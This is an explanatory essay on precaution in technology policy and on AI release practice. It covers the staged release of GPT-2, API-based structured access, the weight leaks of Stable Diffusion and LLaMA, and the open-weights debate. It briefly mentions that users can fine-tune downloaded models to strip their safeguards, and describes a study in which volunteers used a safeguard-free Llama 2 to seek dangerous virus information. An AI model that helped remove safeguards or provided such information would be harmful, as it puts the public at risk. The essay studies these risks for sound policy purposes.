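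Sunstein later suggested two questions that regulators may be able to answer without probabilities: how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, although a country could easily absorb the loss. If the worst case were the death of a large part of the population, the answers to his two questions would favour a ban.

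### The argument from ruin

The statistician and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb rejects this kind of balancing for one class of harm. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot keep playing to win it back, and for humanity ruin would mean something like extinction.

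A small risk of ruin becomes large when it is repeated. If each step carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Taleb and colleagues give one in ten thousand as an example of a risk that looks small. At that rate, the chance of survival is still 99% after 100 steps but falls to about 37% after 10,000.

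They conclude that anyone who keeps taking such risks will eventually meet ruin, which holds if the risk per step stays roughly constant. If the risk started at 1% and people learned enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, they would have about a 98% chance of avoiding ruin forever. The risk of eventual ruin is therefore most worrying for activities that people repeat without getting better at them.

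Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repeated exposure to a risk. They treat a harm that lasts forever as infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Manson's reply to the catastrophe principle applies here too. If a ban also carries some tiny probability of ruin, both sides are infinite and the comparison no longer favours either. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by preferring to remove a dangerous activity rather than add a new intervention, since the intervention could have unforeseen effects. Their advice is easiest to follow before people depend on the activity.

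The argument from ruin applies when a harm would be irreversible and could spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because they consider its dangers well studied and local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and enter much of the world's food.

This classification is less well supported than the arithmetic. They explain how a modified gene might spread but not how it would destroy the global food supply. They consider it enough that the harm could be systemic. A sceptic can accept their argument about repeated risks and still deny that modified crops pose a risk of ruin. By 2024 Sunstein thought that both crops and nuclear power looked badly out of date as examples for worst-case reasoning.

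Taleb and colleagues answer the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by pointing to their principle's limited scope. Someone who crosses the road at the wrong moment does not kill everyone else, and other pedestrians may learn from the accident. Taleb and colleagues welcome experiments whose failures stay local, because these provide information for improvement.

This also indicates when staged release can help. Giving a new medicine to only 50 volunteers limits the damage because side effects do not pass between people. Releasing only 50 insects may not limit it at all, because they can breed in the wild.

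### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who supports using technology to overcome human limitations, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate, which he calls "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Under the principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction. They should rely on available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits people would lose, and keep the measure proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

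The European Commission would accept much of this, since its tests also include proportionality and examining costs. Sunstein, too, wants regulators to consider what people lose through regulation. But he asks them to look at the risks on every side, whereas More gives innovation the benefit of the doubt.

The difference matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a company wants to farm a fast-growing fish in cages at sea, and nobody knows whether escaped fish would displace wild ones. Under strong precaution, the company must show that the farm is safe enough before opening it, while under More's principle it may open the farm unless an opponent can show that the danger justifies a restriction.

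His approach works well for mistakes that people can find and repair, because use often reveals problems that no laboratory test would have found. It is riskier in the case of the fish, because the escaped population may be too large to remove by the time anyone has good evidence. More's requirement of proportionality offers little protection here, because people would have to base their response on a probability that nobody has measured.

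### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of the University of Aston had described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built factories, habits and laws around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He noted that in the early days of motoring, a British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars.

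Precaution and the proactionary principle each deal with half of the dilemma. If a government restricts a technology early, it keeps its power to change course but may never get the information that wider use would have provided. Waiting for proof of harm provides that information, but possibly too late for the government to do much about the harm.

Collingridge's remedy was to make mistakes easier to discover and correct. He favoured small steps, decentralised decisions and flexible designs, and he distrusted projects that require huge investments before anyone knows how well they work. A staged release follows this advice, because it gives people experience with a product while they can still alter or withdraw it.

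However, some effects appear only at full scale. People would have learned from ten cars in a town that brakes fail and horses panic, but not what happens to a city in which nearly everyone drives.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, found a way to value keeping a choice open when a decision is irreversible. For example, a government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam may expect to learn within ten years whether a rare species lives there. It can still build the dam later if it waits, but it cannot restore the valley once it is flooded.

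Comparing only today's average estimates of costs and benefits misses this difference. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the valley has an additional value, now called quasi-option value, even for a government that is indifferent to risk. This value arises because new information might change the decision. If the government would build the dam whatever it learned, waiting would only postpone the electricity.

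Sunstein compares the idea to a stock option and accepts that it can justify spending a limited amount on precautions while more information arrives. But he warns that irreversibility alone doesn't justify precautions, since even an hour spent playing tennis can't be recovered. The change also has to be harmful and fairly large. Precautions can be irreversible too. For example, a country that builds sea walls against a flood that never comes will not recover the money.

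Expecting better information later does not always favour more caution now. Whether to build the dam is an all-or-nothing choice, but people often choose how much of something to do. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich published a model in which a pollutant builds up over time and causes damage of uncertain size. Society chooses how much to emit, learns from research, and then chooses again.

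The prospect of good research affects the first choice in two opposite ways. Lower emissions now leave society more room to respond to the findings. But society will also be able to cut emissions later if the findings are bad, which makes the future less risky and weakens the reason to cut them today.

Attitudes to risk determine which effect is larger. Economists describe these attitudes with a utility function *u*, which shows how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption. Risk aversion, −*u″*/*u′*, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −*u‴*/*u″*, measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. For a standard family of utility functions, Gollier, Jullien and Treich found that the prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

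In a common special case, risk aversion at consumption *c* is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, where γ is a constant. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Many economists think γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of better research would justify somewhat higher emissions today. Irreversibility can change this result, because society may be unable to cut later emissions enough to make up for earlier ones. Someone who argues for caution because "we will know more later" therefore also has to show that waiting preserves a useful choice.

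### What a first stage has to teach

An invented example applies this reasoning to a staged release. A company has built a system that it can use for two periods. Each period at full scale yields 10 if the system is safe and loses 40 if it is harmful. The company puts the probability of harm at 0.15, so the expected value of one period at full scale is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. A full release that the company cannot take back lasts for both periods, so its expected value is 5.

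The company can instead run the system at one-tenth scale in the first period. If the system is harmful, the company detects this with probability *d* and cancels the second period. Otherwise it releases the system in full. The first period is worth a tenth of 2.5, or 0.25. The second is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × (1 − *d*) × 40, or 2.5 + 6*d*, so the staged release is worth 2.75 + 6*d* in total.

The table gives the total over both periods.

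| The system is | Probability | Full release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.85 | 20 | 11 |
| Harmful, and the company detects it in the first stage | 0.15 × *d* | −80 | −4 |
| Harmful, and the company misses it | 0.15 × (1 − *d*) | −80 | −44 |

The staged release is better only if 2.75 + 6*d* is greater than 5, which means that *d* must exceed 0.375. If the first stage cannot detect harm at all, staging lowers the company's expected value by 2.25. If it always detects harm, staging has an expected value of 8.75. In this example, if monitoring is too poor to meet the threshold, the company would do better on average to release the system fully at the start, even though a small first release may look more cautious.

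False alarms raise the required value of *d*. If the first stage also led the company to cancel one safe system in ten, staging would lose another 0.85, and *d* would have to exceed about 0.52.

The result also depends on the full release being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a full release after the first period, with the same chance *d* of detecting harm, that release would be worth 5 + 6*d*, which is always more than staging. In practice, a withdrawal may come too late for people the system has already harmed, but the calculation includes those losses in the 40.

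Using averages like these assumes that gains can make up for losses. That assumption is reasonable for a company that can survive a loss of 80, but Taleb and colleagues would reject the method if the loss meant ruin.

Suppose the system is more dangerous, so that harm causes a loss of 100 per period instead of 40, and the other numbers stay the same. Full release then has an expected value of −13, so a company that considers only full release or none should withhold the system. Staged release is worth −7.15 + 15*d*, which is positive if *d* exceeds about 0.48. So if monitoring is good enough, the company can justify a staged release even though it could not justify a full one.

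## 2019: GPT-2 is released in four steps

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could write coherent text for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. Other attempts were repetitive or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

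In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI named four uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make it much cheaper.

OpenAI had little evidence that people would misuse the model. It had samples of the model's writing, and it had shown that further training on Amazon reviews produced a version that could write reviews with a chosen star rating, but it cited no case of anyone misusing such a model. It published a technical paper, a small version with 124 million parameters and the code for running it, and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was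 unsure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

### Why OpenAI chose size

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no plan to release the larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and adopted what it called a staged release.

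OpenAI had trained four sizes of the same design. The larger models wrote more coherently, so OpenAI expected the smaller ones to be less useful for deception. The table shows the four steps. OpenAI initially gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smallest models (117, 345 and 762 million), so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | What others had done by the end of that month |
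|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for running the model | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector | Researchers in Seattle had built Grover, a similar model, and held back its large versions |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model agreement for sharing with partners | NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters; two students had published a 1.5-billion copy |
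| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report | Other developers had released larger models |

In May OpenAI listed the factors it had considered before the second step, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish something similar, any signs of misuse, the demand for beneficial uses and the advice of experts. OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train an equivalent. It did not state how it weighted the factors or what result would have stopped the release.

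Between the steps, OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's texts, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied biases in its output, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its texts statistically. OpenAI's staff ran their own tests for bias and detection, watched online forums, and spoke to security experts, activists and members of Congress.

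### How credible readers found the texts

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch first had each of the three larger versions write 20 continuations of a *New York Times* article, and picked the three or four most readable. About 66% of readers found the texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the two largest versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the result for the original article.

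Picking the best texts hid differences in the rest, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

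| Version | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. OpenAI concluded that the full model could do little more than the 774-million-parameter version, which made the company more inclined to release it.

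This inference is weaker than it looks. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had released three months earlier, so each release raised the baseline for judging the next. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a release it had already made. An average is also a poor measure of how useful a model is to a propagandist, who can discard bad texts and post good ones. The full model received a perfect score from 19 of its 200 readers and the 774-million version from 14, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two models to an improvement in the best texts. The survey also covered only one news story and did not test spam, impersonation or harassment.

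Many readers noticed mistakes and excused them because the story seemed plausible. None indicated that they thought a machine had written it.

### Propaganda and detectors

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, including the manifestos of several mass murderers. They then had each of the four models generate roughly 50 passages beginning with "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

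The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorted the passages by topic found clear clusters along ideological lines. The models sometimes lapsed, as when the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. The experiment showed that models could be adapted this way but did not measure whether the passages would persuade or recruit anyone.

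If software could reliably recognise machine-written text, websites could filter out much of it. OpenAI's first detector compared the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, where guessing would be right half the time, it was 88% accurate for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. When the models were limited to the 40 most likely next words, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. By November OpenAI had built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, another language model, which identified the full model's texts with about 95% accuracy.

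OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 950 machine posts and 49,950 human ones, so about 98% of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags 999 of each.

The Middlebury researchers tried the detector built into Grover and found that it missed most texts from their fine-tuned models. They were somewhat reassured that it identified human writing almost perfectly, and argued that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would justify suspicion of an account. This argument works only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than one in a hundred human texts.

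The detection work also tested the assumption, behind staging by size, that people can use a smaller model to prepare for a larger one. Detectors trained on a large model's texts worked well on those of smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's texts were worse at recognising a larger model's. Defenders who trained only on the published small model's texts would therefore have been poorly prepared for the next release. OpenAI partly avoided this by publishing sample texts from all four versions in May, six months before it released the full model's weights. The samples let defenders study the full model's writing without giving anyone the means to run it.

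### The search for misuse

OpenAI divided possible abusers of GPT-2 into unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Its staff monitored public forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns.

They found people discussing misuse. OpenAI attributed these discussions to press coverage of its own announcement, and they had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little understanding of the technology. A few described explicit plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code for such uses. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

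This result shows only that, for nine months, less skilled people on the forums OpenAI watched did not visibly turn the published models into working tools. That was useful to know because OpenAI had thought the threat from such people was more immediate.

The search could reveal little about the third group. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. Yet the day after the announcement, the researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) had argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the most likely abuser was a foreign power expanding its existing disinformation campaigns. The chance of detecting harm (*d* in the earlier worked example) was lowest for the group with the greatest expected harm.

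The observations also concerned the smaller models, because OpenAI had not yet published the full one, and they could not establish why misuse was rare. The fears may have been exaggerated, withholding the best version may have worked, or the technology may have been too awkward to use. The scientists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA had dealt with the same ambiguity by testing whether the feared event could happen. The closest equivalents for GPT-2 were the Cornell and Middlebury studies, and both had shown that the feared uses were at least partly possible.

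Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on the original list eventually occurred, but mostly with much better systems that appeared far later, once simple interfaces let people without technical skill use them. He thought the most disruptive use had probably been the mass production of low-grade text to earn money online, which OpenAI had not predicted. Nine months of monitoring could therefore give an accurate picture of misuse in 2019 but little information about the longer term.

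### Outsiders rebuild the model

Howard had estimated that the computing time to replicate GPT-2 would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to do it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the replicators. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, while Google provided the main computing power free through a research programme. He planned to publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After discussions with other researchers, he decided in June not to publish it. His copy also turned out to perform significantly worse than the original, though almost identical in design.

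Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their model. In August, *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, presented a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they tried. Neither student had worked with language models before. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google again supplied the machines. They adapted code from Grover, whose developers had been releasing their work cautiously.

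The students argued that delaying a model's release protects people only if the model is hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not hard. They also believed that such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Because OpenAI had kept its training data private, they built and published a substitute dataset. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

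A developer that holds back alone can therefore delay a capability, but only until the least cautious competent outsider reproduces it. OpenAI's decision gave the public about six months before another model of the same size appeared. For the remaining three months, OpenAI withheld its own model while one of that size was already available. By November larger models were available too, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

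The delay might have been longer if more developers had cooperated. Hugging Face, which develops language software, decided not to release some of its models, and the Israeli company AI21 released only a model comparable to those already public. But Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI mostly could not find out how far other groups had got, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between laboratories.

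Falling training costs would eventually have made even a successful agreement ineffective. Clark estimated in 2024 that a model that cost $50,000 to train in 2019 could by then be trained for about $250. Willison (2024) pointed to code that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He may be right, but fewer copies would not necessarily have meant less access. If OpenAI had published the weights in February, nobody would have needed to rebuild the model to misuse it.

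### The debate over the decision

Many academics in language processing thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. GPT-2 was mainly an enlarged version of a model the same team had published months before, and these academics saw nothing in it that deserved such attention. Howard agreed that it contained no great technical advance, but argued that a tool's effect on society depends on what people can do with it. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by GPT-2.

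The critics were closer to the truth about timing. Clark later conceded that the misuses were further away than OpenAI had thought and, at least as of 2024, less significant. He also wrote that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its claims and had not, for example, tested impersonation. In 2025 OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized relative to the model's apparent power.

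Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, since "too dangerous to publish" makes a product sound appealing. Howard replied that a fair critic would have to engage with OpenAI's published work on malicious uses of AI, whose lead author had helped make the release decision. That work makes sincere concern plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted attention. If OpenAI was right that press coverage had prompted the discussions of misuse it found on forums, the publicity had a downside whatever the motive.

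Howard worried more about who would go without the model. A government could afford to build its own, but small organisations and most independent researchers could not. Those excluded would include people who might develop defences or explain the technology to the public. OpenAI did publish samples and work with four partners. But each partnership took extensive negotiation, and the Brown students wrote that they had repeatedly tried and failed to get technical details from GPT-2's developers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that the arrangement did not scale well, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. They also warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

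OpenAI was also the sole judge of its own release, since it chose the partners, interpreted their findings and decided when to proceed. Partners had to send OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and could not publish without its written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. To address the wider concern about judging its own release, OpenAI consulted outsiders and worked on shared rules for publication with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations. Unlike the American drug regulator, which can stop a trial, none of these outside parties could stop a release.

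*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who receives early access. Researchers who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board could remove that fear. The board would not decide whether the next stage may begin.

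## 2020 to 2026: access through an interface, and weights that cannot be recalled

In June 2020, seven months after it published the full GPT-2, OpenAI began offering a much larger successor, GPT-3, through an API. It kept the weights on its own computers and let approved customers send text to the model. OpenAI could therefore limit or end anyone's use of GPT-3, which it could not do with GPT-2. Many companies followed its example, while others continued to publish weights.

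### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API. Sales would help pay for its research. GPT-3 was so expensive to run that few small businesses could have used the weights. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the model, so it thought it safer to start with an API and broaden access over time.

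OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to offer GPT-3 through an API, so the decision alone is not enough to tell how much safety mattered. In September 2020 it also licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

OpenAI opened its API gradually, starting with a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It was most cautious about applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Customers could reduce the risk by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length. OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021.

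### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned this practice into a general proposal. Under structured access, people can use a model as a tool but do not get the information needed to copy or alter it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

Shevlane doubts that developers can prevent misuse by publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users either could not use the chatbot or found substitute code online and got everything, including the offensive replies. Shevlane classes OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as the same kind of selective disclosure.

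Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses can refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. This is simpler than removing every medical text from the training data, but it works only as long as those customers cannot get a copy of the model elsewhere.

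Requests pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor them. If a customer promised a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, for example, the developer can notice when the customer's software starts sending questions about politics. The developer can also set quotas, which limit abuse and make it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers. If a function turns out to be harmful, the developer can withdraw it for everyone.

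These powers have limits. A developer can see a request for 200 restaurant reviews but may not learn whether the customer posts them as genuine. If the developer closes an account, the user may open another under a different name. Monitoring also affects honest users, and Shevlane wants developers to find ways to enforce their rules while respecting privacy.

A more basic objection is that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access. Governments would still have to create that arrangement, however, and companies set the rules until they do. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly, since an employee, for example, cannot simply start using surveillance software on their boss.

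### What outside researchers lose

How much researchers lose without the weights depends on what they study. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that an API is often enough for testing what a model can do, because testers only need to send prompts and study the answers. Research on changing a model's behaviour usually requires fine-tuning, which some APIs allow in a restricted form. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needs access to nearly the whole model.

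Even researchers who only send prompts depend on the developer's choices. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that companies regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also interfere with research. One group wanted to simulate online behavior, including insults, which most closed models would have suppressed.

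Developers can reduce these losses. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Seger and colleagues describe research APIs that give vetted scientists more freedom to fine-tune models. Both arrangements require staff time, and demand can be high. OpenAI's academic programme for GPT-3 had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020, but it started with very few researchers.

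Even with a model's weights, researchers cannot tell whether it exaggerates a prejudice in its training data unless they also have the data, which many developers of open-weight models withhold.

### The gradient of release

By 2023, developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. Solaiman distinguished six levels of access, which the following table lists with her examples.

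| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See selected results, if the developer publishes any | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get more access over a set period | Whatever it has not yet released | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or chat service | Each request, and who may make it | Midjourney, an image generator |
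| API | Connect their own software and sometimes fine-tune | Each request, and who may make it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model | Who gets a copy first, but not what they do with it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data and rebuild the model | Only later versions | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The second level fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a process, while the others describe forms of access. OpenAI, for example, moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from one level to another by adding an API seven months after offering the model on a website.

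A developer can also restrict a hosted model, an API or a download to people it has approved. If it hosts the model, it can later withdraw that approval. Solaiman considers the restriction unreliable for downloads, since researchers may share their copies with colleagues, but she still thinks it is a useful obstacle.

Her survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open than larger ones. Large companies mostly kept their strongest models closed, and fully open releases came mainly from groups founded to promote openness. Both caution and the wish to sell access may partly explain this pattern.

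*Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up to Solaiman's work, argues that developers should consider how easy a model is to use and how many people it can reach, as well as its place on the gradient. A free chatbot with millions of users may enable more misuse than weights that only a specialist with expensive hardware can run. The chatbot's developer can still intervene, but that becomes harder as the number of users grows.

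### Who gets early access

In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose early users in place of the developer. The board would admit testers from many disciplines and parts of society, and protect the developer from accusations of favouring friends or manipulating public opinion about its product. Government auditors could do the same job.

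The following year, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed a related plan in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022). A developer would announce which models were available for study. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page application stating the purpose, the access required and the possible harms. At least three members of a review board, including the developer, would assess the application, and the board would make a recommendation.

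The developer could still ignore the board, but Liang and colleagues hoped it would seldom do so because others would notice. They expected common standards to emerge from many specific decisions, as case law does. They also wanted conditions for each stage of a release, such as a period for analysis and a safety standard for the model to meet. However, their board would review only applications for research, so a developer could launch a commercial product without consulting it.

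A company could instead give this authority to a board of its own. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could oversee individual releases, much as a hospital's review board oversees experiments on patients. The board's effect would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding.

### Two leaks

In August 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, through a hosted service. The company planned to publish the weights later and had already given copies to researchers. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI officially published them the same month, so the leak only shortened a period of restricted access that was about to end.

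The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA mattered more because Meta had not planned a public release. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights with researchers who applied, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download them. Within another week or so, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

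A leak becomes likely as the number of recipients grows, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) with 1,000. A developer that distributes weights to a large group should therefore be prepared for the public to get them.

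In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone, including most businesses, download its next model, Llama 2, rather than restricting it more tightly than the last.

### The dispute over open weights

A Carnegie Endowment review of the debate (2024) notes that supporters of open weights expect them to speed up innovation and weaken the largest companies' hold on the market, while critics fear that they will help criminals. Kapoor and colleagues add that a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and that people can adapt a model to languages its developer neglected. At a workshop reported on by Princeton CITP, Joelle Pineau, then a leader of AI research at Meta, argued that outside scrutiny also makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard.

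*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* warns in its forewords that people who lack the computers, data or expertise may be unable to use a model even when its weights are public and free to download.

Seger and colleagues accept that openness has done more good than harm so far, but expect that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Publishing a model gives away the most expensive part of the work, which is training it. They estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. A criminal can also fine-tune a published model to add new abilities.

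Advocates of openness reply that publishing ordinary software has generally helped defenders, because more people look for its flaws. Seger and colleagues think this advantage is weaker for AI. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely and send the fix to users automatically. AI developers often do not know why a model behaves dangerously, and their fixes tend to be partial. A safety update may also remove an ability that some users want, so they have a reason to keep the old version.

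They recommend testing larger and larger versions of a model through an API before deciding whether to publish any weights. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, that is a reason not to publish, because users could strip those safeguards from a downloaded copy. This testing delays release, so competitors may win customers in the meantime, and people who would have benefited from the model have to wait.

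Kapoor and colleagues object that much of the debate lacks a proper comparison. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Their framework requires an assessment to answer six questions:

- Who might do what harm?
- How large is this risk without open-weight models?
- How well do existing defences deal with it?
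- What evidence shows that open weights increase it?
- How easily could people defend against the increase?
- What is uncertain, and what does the assessment assume?

In a 2023 experiment, researchers asked volunteers to pretend they wanted to obtain a dangerous virus and gave them a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards. Some obtained much of the relevant information, but the experiment had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model had helped. The RAND Corporation compared teams that had language models and internet access with teams that had only the internet. It found no significant difference in the quality of their attack plans, though that result applies to the models of 2023.

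Kapoor and colleagues found that past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams and cyberattacks, mostly did not establish the marginal risk. They concluded that this risk was low in only some cases, such as the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. They expected these assessments to change as models and defences improved, and their judgement on software flaws predates the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

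Seger and colleagues agree with Kapoor and colleagues on the need for careful risk assessments, and both groups accept that nobody can recall published weights. They differ mainly on what to do while the evidence is poor. A developer that publishes first and studies misuse later can apply the results only to its next release. But if it waits for proof that publication adds no risk, it may never publish. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether the developer can learn something important before publishing, as in the earlier example of the dam.

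Marginal risk can also be misleading over a series of releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next, as happened with GPT-2. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open-weight models existed.

In 2023, President Biden ordered a report on models with published weights. The report, by a Commerce Department agency, the NTIA (2024), advised the government not to restrict the weights of models then available, but to collect evidence of risks and remain able to respond quickly. The agency chose this as a middle course between restricting weights and simply promoting openness. It is consistent with weak precaution, because the government prepares to act without requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. But if monitoring revealed a dangerous ability in a published model, the government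 could restrict only later models.

### Testing a deliberately misused model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it released them.

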